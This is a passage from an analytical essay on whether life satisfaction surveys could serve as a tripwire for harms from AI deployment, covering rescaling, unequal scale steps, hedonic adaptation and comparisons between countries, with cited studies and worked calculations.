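| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 to 4.67 | 4.66 to 3.26 or 2.66 |

Ukraine is an example of how the correction works. In 2023, during the Russian invasion, Ukrainians rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56 on average, although the average rating given in 2018 was only 4.66. Prati and Senik raise the remembered score by 0.12, to 6.68, to allow for errors of memory. Ukrainians rated their current lives in 2023 at 4.67, which is 2.01 points lower. If both ends of the scale moved together, Ukrainians lost about two points of wellbeing while the published average rose by 0.01. If only the top end moved, they lost 1.4 points.

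This would be a very bad result for a tripwire, since few harms are as obvious as an invasion. But the comparison skips the years between the two surveys, so it can't show whether Ukrainians' answers rose before the invasion and then dropped. Millions of people also left the country, so the surveys did not cover the same population. Reported scores sometimes do respond to war, since most of the largest national falls have been in or near conflict zones.

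Helliwell and colleagues credited the stable wellbeing scores during the pandemic to kindness and online contact. The correction suggests another explanation, that people under lockdown may have lowered their idea of the best possible life and rated themselves against that. Prati and Senik point out that major anxiety and depressive disorders increased by about 25% worldwide, which fits poorly with the idea that people were as well off as before.

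The German evidence is stronger than the French. In 2022 a German panel survey asked people how satisfied they had been in each of several earlier years. Their answers averaged 7.17 for 2019 and 6.58 for 2020. Both averages come from the same interviews, so an error that affected all remembered years equally would not change the difference between them. However, by 2022 the year 2020 had a reputation as a terrible year, and some people may have relied on that reputation instead of remembering how they felt.

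In 2020, during the pandemic, the survey asked people in France to rate their current lives and their lives a year earlier. Both ratings averaged 6.72. The corrected fall of 0.11 therefore comes entirely from the 0.12 that Prati and Senik add to correct for memory, a figure they estimated from Americans. Without that adjustment, French wellbeing was flat in 2020, while the published average rose by 0.12.

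### Can people remember how satisfied they were?

If people misremember their past satisfaction, the correction wrongly counts that error as a change in how they use the scale. Prati and Senik estimated this error by interviewing 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and asking in the second interview where they had stood on the scale at the time of the first. Two weeks is probably too short for people's idea of the best possible life to change much. The remembered scores were on average 0.12 points lower than the original ones.

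They then assume that the average error is the same after five years as after two weeks. To test this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their incomes from one and two years earlier, and found errors of about the same size for both. But people may have beliefs about how their satisfaction changes that they don't have about their incomes. Fabian describes an experiment in which students took a study skills course that had no effect. Students who rated themselves 6 out of 10 both before and after the course later remembered having started at 4, because they expected a course to help. People who believe that life generally gets better could make the same mistake when recalling their satisfaction five years ago, but would hardly make it for two weeks ago.

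The American result is sensitive to memory errors because they add up along the chain. Across its nine five-year steps, people remembered their past scores as 0.74 points lower, on average, than the scores people gave at the time. A memory error of that size could account for the whole gap, without any change in how people use the scale. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found a clear rise in wellbeing. But nobody has measured the true error over five years, and even after two weeks it was 0.44 in a sample of 293 South Africans.

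A more awkward problem is that in 2026 Prati and Senik treat most of the gap between remembered and original happiness scores as rescaling, when in 2022 they treated the same kind of gap as a bias in memory. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022) analysed surveys of more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany. People on average understated their past happiness, as the 2026 correction assumes, but unhappy people tended to exaggerate how much their lives had got worse.

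This matters most for Ukraine. Adding 0.12 to the remembered score makes sense if people recall the past as worse than it was. But people living through a war may well remember peacetime as better than it was, and then the remembered score should be lowered instead. For memory error to explain the whole corrected fall, Ukrainians would have to overrate their lives in 2018 by about 1.9 points. That would be a huge error, and it would be strange if the war hadn't made their lives worse. But an error half that size would still cut the estimated fall roughly in half.

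Some evidence suggests that the corrected scores reflect real changes in satisfaction. In the German panel, events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.1% of the changes in people's reported scores and 1.5% to 2.2% of the changes in their corrected scores. In a smaller British panel, the figures were 2.8% and 10% to 11%. Corrected scores also agreed much better with people's statements about whether they were more satisfied than a year ago, but this is weak support because the same faulty memory could affect both answers. Stronger evidence is that changes in the corrected scores better predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year. They predicted who would leave unemployment only about as well as the reported scores did.

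The method in Kaiser (2022), *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, relies less on memory. People only have to say whether they are more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year ago, without putting a number on the past. Using British data, Kaiser found that whatever makes people more satisfied typically also makes them score more strictly, and whatever makes them less satisfied makes them score more leniently. Unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on scale use. This suggests that the surveys understate the harm of losing a job, which is one of the harms a tripwire on AI would most need to detect.

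Prati and Senik's German results suggest instead that rescaling exaggerates the harm of unemployment. Becoming unemployed lowered reported satisfaction by 0.84 points, but corrected satisfaction by only 0.50 or 0.74, depending on how the scale moved. Kaiser's method is also open to bias, because unhappy people may say that life has got worse when it hasn't. So it remains unclear whether rescaling hides or exaggerates the harm.

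### How much rescaling can a tripwire tolerate?

Fabian concludes that rescaling undermines the use of life satisfaction scores in welfare analysis, particularly for comparing the costs and benefits of policies. If one policy changes people's standards more than another, the scores will make one look better even if both do equal good. Scores could also fail to reflect much of a society's progress, because people whose lives are improving may give the same number every year.

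One reply is that people's use of the scale changes little. Fabian cites a review of 19 studies of patients, whose standards often change during illness, that found mostly small changes in scale use. Fabian answers that small changes could still distort comparisons between policies and build up over many years. Another reply is that faulty memory explains the effect, so Fabian ran two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, designed to make that explanation unconvincing. Respondents drew their life satisfaction over a whole period as a line on a single graph, which forced them to use one scale throughout. The results suggested that people often see their lives as improving even when their yearly answers would be identical.

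People also seem to notice their standards changing. Prati and Senik asked 1,627 Americans how their idea of the best possible life had changed over five years. It had risen for 42% and fallen for 20%. Only 30% thought that neither their best nor their worst possible life had changed.

*A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* (Plant, 2020) gives a reason to expect more stability. People who answer a vague question want to be understood, so they look for the interpretation that others are likely to choose too. Similarly, two strangers who had to meet in New York without agreeing on a place might both go to Grand Central Station. Plant guesses that people take the ends of a scale to be the highest and lowest levels that occur in practice, and treat the steps between them as equal. If so, the ends should move only when the range of real lives changes. This is less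 reassuring for AI than it is in ordinary times, because many people expect AI to change what a good life can be.

A tripwire can tolerate more error than a cost-benefit analysis because it only has to detect a large fall, but slow rescaling could still matter. In the version where both ends of the scale move together, Prati and Senik's estimates imply that the scale rose by about 0.12 points a year in both the United States and France. If real wellbeing stopped growing while standards kept rising at that rate, the reported average would fall by 0.2 points in less than two years. Standards might also stop rising, however, since they may depend on improvements in wellbeing.

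Sudden rescaling is the greater danger, because it could hide the kind of harm a tripwire is meant to catch. The best available protection is to ask people about the past as well as the present. In 2009, Gallup dropped the World Poll question that asked people about their lives five years earlier, and it brought the question back in 2023. Prati and Senik recommend asking people every year how their lives were one year earlier. They also recommend asking at least once how their lives were two weeks earlier, to estimate memory error in each population.

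If people rated the present far below their remembered past while the published average stayed flat, that would be a reason to investigate, but a poor reason to halt deployment automatically. Unhappiness affects how people remember the past, so widespread gloom could make the past look better and set off an alarm even if there were no new harm.

### Unequal steps

Even if the ends of the scale never moved, the steps between them might be unequal. In the best-known version of this objection, the economists Bond and Lang argued in 2019 that stretching some steps and squeezing others could reverse almost any finding based on such scales. A higher number would still mean more satisfaction, so researchers can't rule out unequal steps from the answers alone.

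Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ask how much stretching it would take to reverse a finding, and whether people use scales that unevenly. They start from the gaps between neighbouring answers. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten gaps, and their widths are set to add up to 1. The "cost" of a distortion is the standard deviation of the gaps, divided by the largest standard deviation possible:

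$$C = \frac{\text{SD}(\text{gaps})}{\text{max SD}(\text{gaps})}$$

*C* is 0 if all the gaps are equal, and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. If one gap is three times as wide as each of the other nine, it takes up 0.25 of the scale and the others take up about 0.083 each. The standard deviation of the ten widths is then 0.05, and the largest it could be is 0.3, so *C* is about 0.17.

That is close to what people do. In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States a question about life satisfaction. The adults then moved markers along a line to show how far apart they had thought the numbers were. The markers started in random places, and Kaiser and Lepinteur adjusted for people who had not bothered to move them far enough. Among people who passed the checks on attention and understanding, *C* averaged 0.174. About 36% said they had meant the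 steps to be equal, and very few had a *C* above 0.5.

Other methods mostly gave values between 0.12 and 0.17. In one of them, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units. A pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute found tentative evidence that people use these scales in roughly equal steps. The unevenness seems to differ from person to person without much pattern, so some of it should cancel out in a national average. But Kaiser and Lepinteur tested only two countries, both rich.

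They then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. For about 60% of the estimates, some distortion could reverse the sign of the effect. Distortions as mild as the ones people actually show (*C* up to 0.20) could reverse about 25%. These mild distortions reversed almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Bond and Lang were therefore right that reversals are possible in principle, but much less right about how likely they are.

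The size of an effect is less certain than its direction. Using American data, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate that someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year to offset the effect of unemployment on their life evaluation. Allowing for mild distortion of the scale, the figure could range from $186,000 to $312,000. A threshold on mean wellbeing depends on the size of changes, so a fall of 0.2 points could represent noticeably more or less lost wellbeing depending on where on the scale it happened.

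If the steps on the scale are unequal, the average score can rise while average wellbeing falls. Suppose half the population moves from 7 to 9 and the other half from 4 to 3. The average score goes up by 0.5. But if the step between 3 and 4 is three times as wide as the others, the second half has lost 3 units of wellbeing and the first half has gained only 2. AI could raise the average score in this way if it made comfortable people more comfortable and struggling people worse off.

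There is a simple check for this, which follows from the mathematics that Kaiser and Lepinteur use. The change in the average can be written as

$$\Delta M = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} g_k \, \Delta F_k$$

where *F*ₖ is the share of people who answer *k* or lower, and *g*ₖ is the width of the step from *k* to *k* + 1. If all ten shares rise, wellbeing has fallen however wide the steps are. If some rise and others fall, as in the example, the verdict depends on the widths, and a panel should look at who lost before trusting the average. The check works only if the numbers still mean what they meant before, because rescaling could move all ten shares at once.

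## Would people adapt to harm, so that no fall appeared?

Even if people kept using the scale the same way, a harm could disappear from the averages because they got used to it. The example tripwire requires two bad years in a row, so it would miss a harm that people recover from within a year. A slow harm might never lower the averages if people adapted to each year's loss before the next one came.

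### The lottery winners and the accident victims

In 1971 the psychologists Brickman and Campbell argued that people adapt to nearly everything. They thought the feelings caused by good or bad fortune fade, just as people stop noticing a smell after a while in a room. This idea is called the hedonic treadmill, and Easterlin later applied it to income. If people do adapt this way, a tripwire could detect a harm only briefly.

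The best-known evidence for adaptation comes from a very small study. In *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a comparison group of 22 people. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The paralysed people were less happy, but their average was still above the middle of the scale.

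The study's data don't show that people adapt even to paralysis, though many psychologists read them that way. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) calculates that the paralysed group was 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group. On a ladder with a standard deviation of 2 points, that would be a gap of 1.5 points. The study also measured everyone's happiness only once (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018, *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*), so nobody knows how happy the paralysed people had been before.

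### What panel studies found

Panel studies can compare people with their own earlier answers. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used twenty years of the German household panel, with more than 130,000 yearly answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how far satisfaction was from people's usual level, after allowing for things like income and health. An asterisk marks figures that could easily be due to chance.

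| Event | Year before | First year | Second year | After five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, men | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.23 | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.15* |
| Death of spouse, men | −0.14* | −1.02 | −0.21* | +0.31 |
| Death of spouse, women | −0.53 | −1.02 | −0.32 | +0.32 |
| Divorce, men | −0.49 | −0.07* | +0.14* | +0.56 |
| Divorce, women | −0.02* | −0.05* | 0.00* | +0.30 |

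The unemployment figures cover only people who were still out of work. Men had barely adapted after several years, although the last column includes only 70 answers from men and 33 from women. Widowed people suffered the largest drop but had mostly recovered by the second year. Divorce appears almost harmless because the unhappy years came before it.

Lucas and colleagues found a much slower recovery from bereavement in the same German survey. Widowed people took about eight years to return to nearly their earlier satisfaction. The choice of baseline may explain the disagreement. Clark and colleagues compare the years after a death with all of a person's other years, including the last year of the marriage, when many wives were already less satisfied. A baseline that includes part of the harm makes recovery look faster. More recently, in *Dramatic effects but fast adaptation*, Asselmann and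 Specht (2023) found fast recovery in the same survey among 989 people who had lost a partner and 276 who had lost a child.

Disability seems to have more lasting effects. In German and British panels, Lucas found moderate to large drops in satisfaction and very little recovery over the following years. People certified as 100% disabled were 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level. But many of them were older people whose health was still getting worse, as *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (Replication Index, 2026) points out, so their answers are weak evidence of how a younger person would adapt to a stable disability.

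Luhmann and colleagues combined many such studies in a meta-analysis in 2012. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, the research as a whole suggests that people usually adapt to divorce within a few years and to bereavement more slowly, while the effects of unemployment and disability last longer. Researchers still disagree about whether unemployment continues to reduce wellbeing after people find work. According to Replication Index, any such effect is small and probably due to lost income, but a recent German study found effects at least five years after people returned to work.

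Major life events affect people's judgements of their lives for longer than they affect their feelings, as Buecker et al. (2023) note. Some research finds that unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but feel about as good from day to day because they spend more time on leisure. The ladder would therefore probably show a fall from mass unemployment for longer than Gallup's questions about yesterday would.

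Even the ladder can stop reflecting a change that people still care about. In a randomised trial in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shacks made of materials like cardboard and tin. They remained more satisfied with their housing, but the gain in their satisfaction with life as a whole had disappeared after about 28 months. Replication Index attributes this to people not thinking about their housing when they judge their whole lives. A lasting harm to one part of life could likewise stop affecting ladder scores.

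### How a slow harm could escape

A sudden harm is fairly easy to catch, because the average drops before people have had time to adapt. A slow harm is harder to catch, and whether a tripwire does so depends on what each year's score is compared with. A yearly-change rule might go off if the average fell by at least 0.2 points from one year to the next. A fixed-baseline rule, like the example tripwire, would go off only if the average stayed at least 0.2 points below its pre-harm level for two years in a row.

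To see how adaptation affects these rules, take a model that Luhmann and Intelisano describe, from Frederick and Loewenstein. People judge their circumstances, *X*, against a standard, *A*, that follows their recent experience:

$$A_t = aX_{t-1} + (1-a)A_{t-1}$$

The number *a* is the speed of adaptation. If *a* is 0.4, the standard moves 40% of the way towards last year's circumstances each year. For simplicity, suppose satisfaction rises and falls one for one with *X* − *A*.

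Now suppose that AI makes life worse by enough to lower average satisfaction by 0.6 points if nobody adapted. This could happen in a single year, or at 0.06 points a year for ten years. The table shows how far the average would be below its starting level in each case.

| Year | Sudden, no adaptation | Sudden, *a* = 0.4 | Slow, no adaptation | Slow, *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
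| 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The sudden harm sets off both rules by the second year, even with adaptation. The slow harm never sets off the yearly-change rule, because wellbeing never falls far enough in a single year. Without adaptation, it sets off the fixed-baseline rule in year five. The baseline has to be fixed because an average of the previous three years would fall along with wellbeing, and the gap between the two would never exceed 0.12.

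With adaptation, neither rule detects the slow harm. The measured fall approaches a limit of 0.06/0.4 = 0.15 points, however long the decline continues. After fifty years, circumstances would be 3 points worse but the average would be only 0.15 points lower. If people adapted half as fast, the limit would be 0.30 points and the fixed-baseline rule would trigger in year six.

Much depends on how fast people adapt. The German figures imply a speed of about 0.7 for widowed women and close to zero for unemployed men, so a fixed baseline should catch a slow harm if it resembles unemployment. But most of this research follows single events, as *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* notes, and applying it to a gradual loss is a stretch. The economist Stevenson gives an example of such a loss in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. Americans spent an average of 60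 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020. That is a drop of a little over two minutes each year, which few people would notice.

A harm can also last so long that the people answering the survey have never known anything better. Stevenson points out that British output per head rose between 1760 and 1840 while real wages barely rose, so a typical person born near the start could finish their working life without benefiting. Some evidence suggests that growing up with a condition is different from getting used to it. A 2014 study found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later, and how long they had lived with it didn't explain the difference. After thirty years of slow harm, a large share of Gallup's respondents would have no earlier life to compare with.

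### Contentment with deprivation

Some philosophers think that contentment after a loss can itself be part of the harm. Jon Elster discussed this using the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, but only because it can't have them. Preferences that shrink to fit what is available are called adaptive preferences.

Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so measures of happiness understate how deprived they are. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently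 felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to see it as unjust. Their discontent then rose, so a wellbeing tripwire would have counted the programme as a harm.

The usual reply is that outsiders are often wrong about what matters to other people. Outsiders consistently overestimate how unhappy disabled people are, because they picture what someone has lost and forget the friends, food and work that remain. Among people with spinal cord injuries, having enough money predicts life satisfaction better than the level of the injury does. An expert who dismissed these people's answers as adaptive preferences would be putting a guess ahead of what they know about their own lives.

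Both sides have a point. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation includes changes in judgement, coping strategies and help from other people, as well as something like getting used to a smell. People's contentment is good evidence that nothing important is missing if they have also lived the alternative and wouldn't go back to it, but much weaker evidence if they have never seen an alternative or would be punished for wanting one. Deprivation doesn't always produce contentment, or Afghanistan's very low score on the ladder would be hard to explain.

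### Why it matters whether people have recovered

Suppose two people lose their jobs to AI and their scores fall from 7 to 5. Three years later both answer 7 again. One has made new friends and enjoys the days as much as before. The other is just as miserable as in the first year, but now uses 7 to mean a good life for someone without a job. Researchers can't easily tell from a survey that the first person has adapted and the second has rescaled, and neither person's score would now trigger the tripwire.

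Morally, though, the two cases are very different. Most of the harm to the person who has recovered is in the past, so they may be owed compensation for three bad years, but halting AI now would do little for them. The other person's wellbeing is still two points lower than it would otherwise be, a loss of 20 point-years over a decade, and removing the cause would still help. A government that treated every recovered score as a recovered person would abandon people who still needed help, but if it assumed that nobody ever really recovers, it might restrict a technology to prevent harm that had already ended.

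Adaptive preferences are a harder case, because the person really does feel better, but only after giving up on something they used to want. A hedonist would say the harm is over, while Sen would say it continues if the person is still deprived of something important, such as health or education.

### People who already live without work

Mass automation is the slow harm that people most often expect from AI, and many people already live without a job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reviews the evidence about them. It compares groups that include the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, citizens of the Gulf states and spouses who depend on a partner's income.

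More than 90% of retirees in large American panels are satisfied with their lives. In one study, about 70% went through retirement with little change in wellbeing, and another 25% declined at first and then recovered. But 20% to 30% of retirees feel that they were forced to retire, and their wellbeing declines more like that of the unemployed. Mothers at home show a similar pattern. In one study, those who wanted a job fared even worse than mothers who worked out of necessity and would rather have been at home. Chan and colleagues conclude that having a choice matters more than having a job.

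Most people keep working even when they can afford to stop. In studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85% to 89% kept working, even in an American study where the average prize was $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or work shorter hours. This suggests that people would miss something if AI took their jobs, even if a government replaced all their income.

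Social norms also seem to explain part of the harm of unemployment, which hurts people less when their partner or many others in their region are out of work. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age, their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Some of this could be rescaling, if people expect less of a retired person's life. But a wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

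A wellbeing tripwire could be more sensitive to partial automation than to full automation, provided people still had enough to live on. If AI took a fifth of all jobs, the people who lost them would probably stay dissatisfied, and some of those still working might become less satisfied because they feared being next. If AI took nearly all jobs, the stigma of unemployment might disappear and scores might recover.

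Wellbeing scores could recover while other losses remain. Early retirement causes a measurable decline in cognitive ability. Danish workers who lost their jobs in plant closures had a 79% higher risk of death in the year of the job loss, and the risk was still 11% higher 20 years later. In the Gulf states, public-sector jobs gave citizens high life satisfaction but also made them dependent on the state, which became a problem when oil prices crashed. People could be just as satisfied while they lost control to AI. Higher incomes might also raise ladder scores without replacing the purpose that work gave people. Stevenson reports that people in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives have an important purpose or meaning.

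All of this evidence comes from societies in which most adults are expected to work. Retirees can look back on a career, and lottery winners can go back to work if they get bored. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that future societies may differ greatly from these. They think the evidence applies best to the near future and to uneven automation, because today's norms would mostly survive in those cases. The evidence is a much weaker guide to how people would feel about their lives if they had grown up never expecting to work.

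## Can answers from different countries be combined into one number?

Even if each person's answers stayed meaningful over the years, a world average would have to combine answers given in many languages and under different customs about boasting and complaining. Finns score about three points higher than Indians on the ladder, and they probably have easier lives on average, but it is much less clear that a Finn and an Indian who both answer 6 are equally satisfied.

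### What it takes to compare two countries

A set of questions has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. To test for this, researchers ask several questions about one topic and model how people in each country answer them:

$$x_j = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is a person's answer to question *j*, η is their latent wellbeing and ε is random error. The loading λ is how far the answer moves when latent wellbeing rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the answer that people in country *c* typically give at some fixed level of wellbeing. Researchers then check for three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

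- Configural invariance: in every country, the questions all reflect one underlying thing.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are also equal, so the same improvement in people's lives moves their answers equally far everywhere.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal too, so equally satisfied people give the same answers everywhere.

Only scalar invariance allows a fair comparison of national averages. If the intercept is 5 in one country and 6 in another, two equally satisfied populations will appear one point apart.

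Answers can pass a test for scalar invariance and still not be comparable across countries. The test looks for questions that are out of line with the others, so if people in one country raised all their answers in step, they would just look more satisfied. Nobody can run the test on Gallup's ladder, because it is a single question.

### What the tests find

The largest test, *Life satisfaction around the world*, analysed answers from 56,968 adults in 65 nations and 40 languages to the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a set of five statements that people agree or disagree with. The scale's structure was the same everywhere, and its loadings (how strongly each statement tracks satisfaction) were close to equal. The intercepts were not, so equally satisfied people in different countries can give different answers to the same statement. Requiring equal intercepts worsened a standard measure of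 the model's fit by 0.108; the usual limit is about 0.010. All five statements worked identically in only seven of the 72 national groups, and three of those seven had answered in English.

The researchers could still compare most countries by using a weaker standard. They required equal intercepts for only the two statements that varied least, and dropped three groups whose answers fitted badly or were too unreliable. But the comparison is only as good as those two statements, and neither had a stable intercept in more than 47 of the 72 groups. Also, most participants were online volunteers, so they may not represent their countries.

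The trouble seems to come mainly from comparing people across countries and languages. In the same data, comparisons between men and women and between age groups passed the strictest test. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* (Joshanloo, 2022) found full scalar invariance between groups within the Netherlands. But in an earlier review, 10 of 11 studies comparing countries found at most equal loadings. Even the comparison of Mexican and Colombian students, who share a language, reached only that level in *Factorial Invariance of the Satisfaction with Life Scale*.

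### Why similar lives get different numbers

Part of the explanation is response style, a person's habits in answering any survey question. Some people agree with nearly everything, some prefer the ends of the scale and others stay near the middle. School may teach some of these habits. Márquez-Padilla and Álvarez found that a country's school pass mark is related to its average wellbeing score, presumably because both reflect local ideas about what counts as a good number.

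Some people use only a few points on the scale, such as the top, middle and bottom. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that less educated people are more likely to do this, and that income also predicts it, though less strongly. If education improved, a country's average could move simply because more people used the whole scale, which is a problem for a tripwire based on that average.

Translation is another source of difference. The 65-nation survey was available in more than one language in six countries, and the intercepts differed between languages in all six, though only slightly in Canada, China and India. Different kinds of people may have chosen each language, so the translations may not have caused these differences. Even when a translation has no mistakes, people in different places can think of different things when they read the same question. In one study, Germans who discussed what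 life satisfaction means focused on basic needs such as having somewhere to live, while Chinese participants talked about good living conditions such as a high income.

People may also disagree about whether the top of the scale is best. Nilsson and colleagues found that British adults would, on average, prefer to be at 8.4 on the ladder. Where people value balance or modesty more highly, the preferred step could be lower still, and a 7 might describe a life that needs no improvement. Smith, Frieling and colleagues (2025), in *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being*, list calm, low-energy good feelings and the quality of relationships among the things that current measures capture poorly. They add that there is still little evidence that the proposed replacements are reliable or valid.

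### Very satisfied with very little money

Some low-income communities that global polls rarely reach report high life satisfaction. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries. The interviewees, many of them Indigenous, lived mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64% of households had received any cash during the study period, and at most sites the estimated income was below $1,000 per person a year. Yet average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and above 8 at four sites. In Gallup's data, by comparison, no country with a GDP per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5 on the ladder.

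The two surveys asked different questions, which accounts for some of the gap. People usually rate their life satisfaction higher than their position on the ladder. The difference was 0.3 to 0.6 points in older comparisons and one point in the most recent, and it tends to be larger in poor countries. Galbraith and colleagues chose their sites for a study of climate change, so the average doesn't represent small-scale societies in general. One site averaged only 5.1.

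Still, a difference of a point can't explain scores above 8. Unfamiliarity with number scales doesn't seem to explain them either, since people who had visual aids gave similar answers on average. Scores depended much more on the village than on individual wealth. The researchers point out in Scientific American's *Societies with Little Money Are among the Happiest on Earth* that these people lack money but not basic necessities. Strong relationships and time in nature may make their lives good in ways that income figures don't reflect.

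But it is also possible that people in some of these places don't take the question as a request to rate their lives. In *Happy just because*, a study of three other Indigenous societies, people who gave positive answers often offered no detailed reason for them. Average satisfaction there was only slightly above neutral.

### The Global Flourishing Study

The Global Flourishing Study, a newer survey, ranks countries very differently from Gallup's ladder. It interviews the same people every year, using Gallup's fieldworkers. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories. The researchers averaged people's answers to ten questions about happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Indonesia came top with 8.47, followed by Mexico and the Philippines.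 Japan came last with 5.93, and Sweden, which usually does very well on the ladder, was 18th.

The choice of question explains part of this. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to compare the ladder with a plain question about life satisfaction. In all 22 countries, answers to the plain question matched people's other answers more closely. Padgett and colleagues think switching to it would considerably change the world rankings and draw attention to middle-income countries such as Indonesia. They caution that the survey included no low-income countries and that some peculiarity of the survey may have contributed to the result.

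Their figures also give a reason for caution about combining countries. The average correlation between life satisfaction and the other questions was 0.72 in Hong Kong but only 0.24 in Kenya. The different parts of people's lives may vary more independently in Kenya. Life satisfaction scores may also be noisier there, or mean something different.

Self-ratings can also be inconsistent with objective measures. Tim Lomas, a psychologist who works on the study, says in Human Progress' *Is Progress Making Us Miserable* that Nigerians rate their physical health higher than Americans rate theirs, although Americans live much longer. Nigerians may be comparing themselves with the people around them, which is sensible but makes the ratings a poor basis for comparing the two countries.

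### Putting answers on a common scale

Researchers have tried to correct for these differences by asking everyone to rate the same thing. In 2004, King and colleagues proposed using anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Suppose a survey describes Maria, who has a steady job but is often lonely, and asks how satisfied she is with her life. Two respondents both rate their own lives 6, but one gives Maria a 4 and the other gives her an 8. The first is apparently better off than Maria, and the second worse off. With several characters, researchers can place everyone on a common scale.

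The correction can reverse a result. When King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, the Chinese respondents reported having more, but they had less when their answers were measured against the vignettes.

The method assumes that people judge Maria by the standard they apply to themselves and that everyone imagines the same Maria. The economist Angus Deaton doubts this. Someone with a large family may assume that Maria has one too, and people may differ in how much they sympathise with her.

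Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, extend the idea to what they call calibration questions, which include pictures as well as vignettes. One shows a grey circle and asks how dark it is, from 0 to 100. The circle is the same for everyone, so systematic differences between people's answers should reflect how they use the scale. The correction works as follows:

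1. Each person answers 18 calibration questions, nine with pictures and nine with vignettes.
2. A straight line relates the person's ratings to those of a typical respondent: rating = *a* + *b* × typical rating. The "shifter" *a* moves all of someone's answers up or down, and the "stretcher" *b* spreads them out or squeezes them together.
3. The line shows what number this person would give to an average level of wellbeing, and researchers compare that with the person's actual answer.

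Suppose someone gives 40 and 70 to two circles that a typical person rates 30 and 80. Then *b* is 30/50 = 0.6 and *a* is 40 − 0.6 × 30 = 22. If this person rates their life satisfaction at 64, the equivalent on the typical person's scale is (64 − 22)/0.6 = 70. With so few questions, one person's line is too noisy to trust, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other group statistics instead.

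They tested this on 3,358 Americans recruited online. The correction hardly changed which groups were more satisfied with their lives, but it changed several results about anxiety. People used the scale more similarly around 70, the average for life satisfaction, than around 55, the average for the anxiety question. If that holds elsewhere, a world average would be less reliable, because the population-weighted ladder score is about 5.3 out of 10, close to where people used the scale less similarly.

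The correction seems to remove real distortion. When people rated their own height from 0 to 100, the corrected ratings followed their height in feet and inches more closely, with a standardised measure of the relationship rising from 0.49 to 0.85.

Calibration questions also assume that people agree on which circle is darker, and that they use the scale the same way for circles as for their own lives. The second assumption is only partly true. On average, about three-fifths of the differences in how people used the scale came from general habits, and the rest depended on the topic. The test also included only Americans. Kaiser, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

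Gallup's interviewers also can't show people a circle over the phone. Where interviewers can show pictures, repeating the same ones every year would help a tripwire. If people began to give lower numbers to an unchanged circle, investigators would know that the way people use number scales in general had shifted. They could not use the pictures to detect a change in people's idea of the best possible life, because people don't use that idea when they rate a circle.

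### Why changes are easier to compare than levels

A steady error drops out when a tripwire compares one year with another, and so do some national differences in how people answer. The world average in year *t* can be written as

$$M_t = \sum_c p_c\,(a_c + s_c W_{ct})$$

where *p* is a country's share of the total weight, *W* is its true average wellbeing, and *a* and *s* are its typical shifter and stretcher. If only wellbeing changes, then

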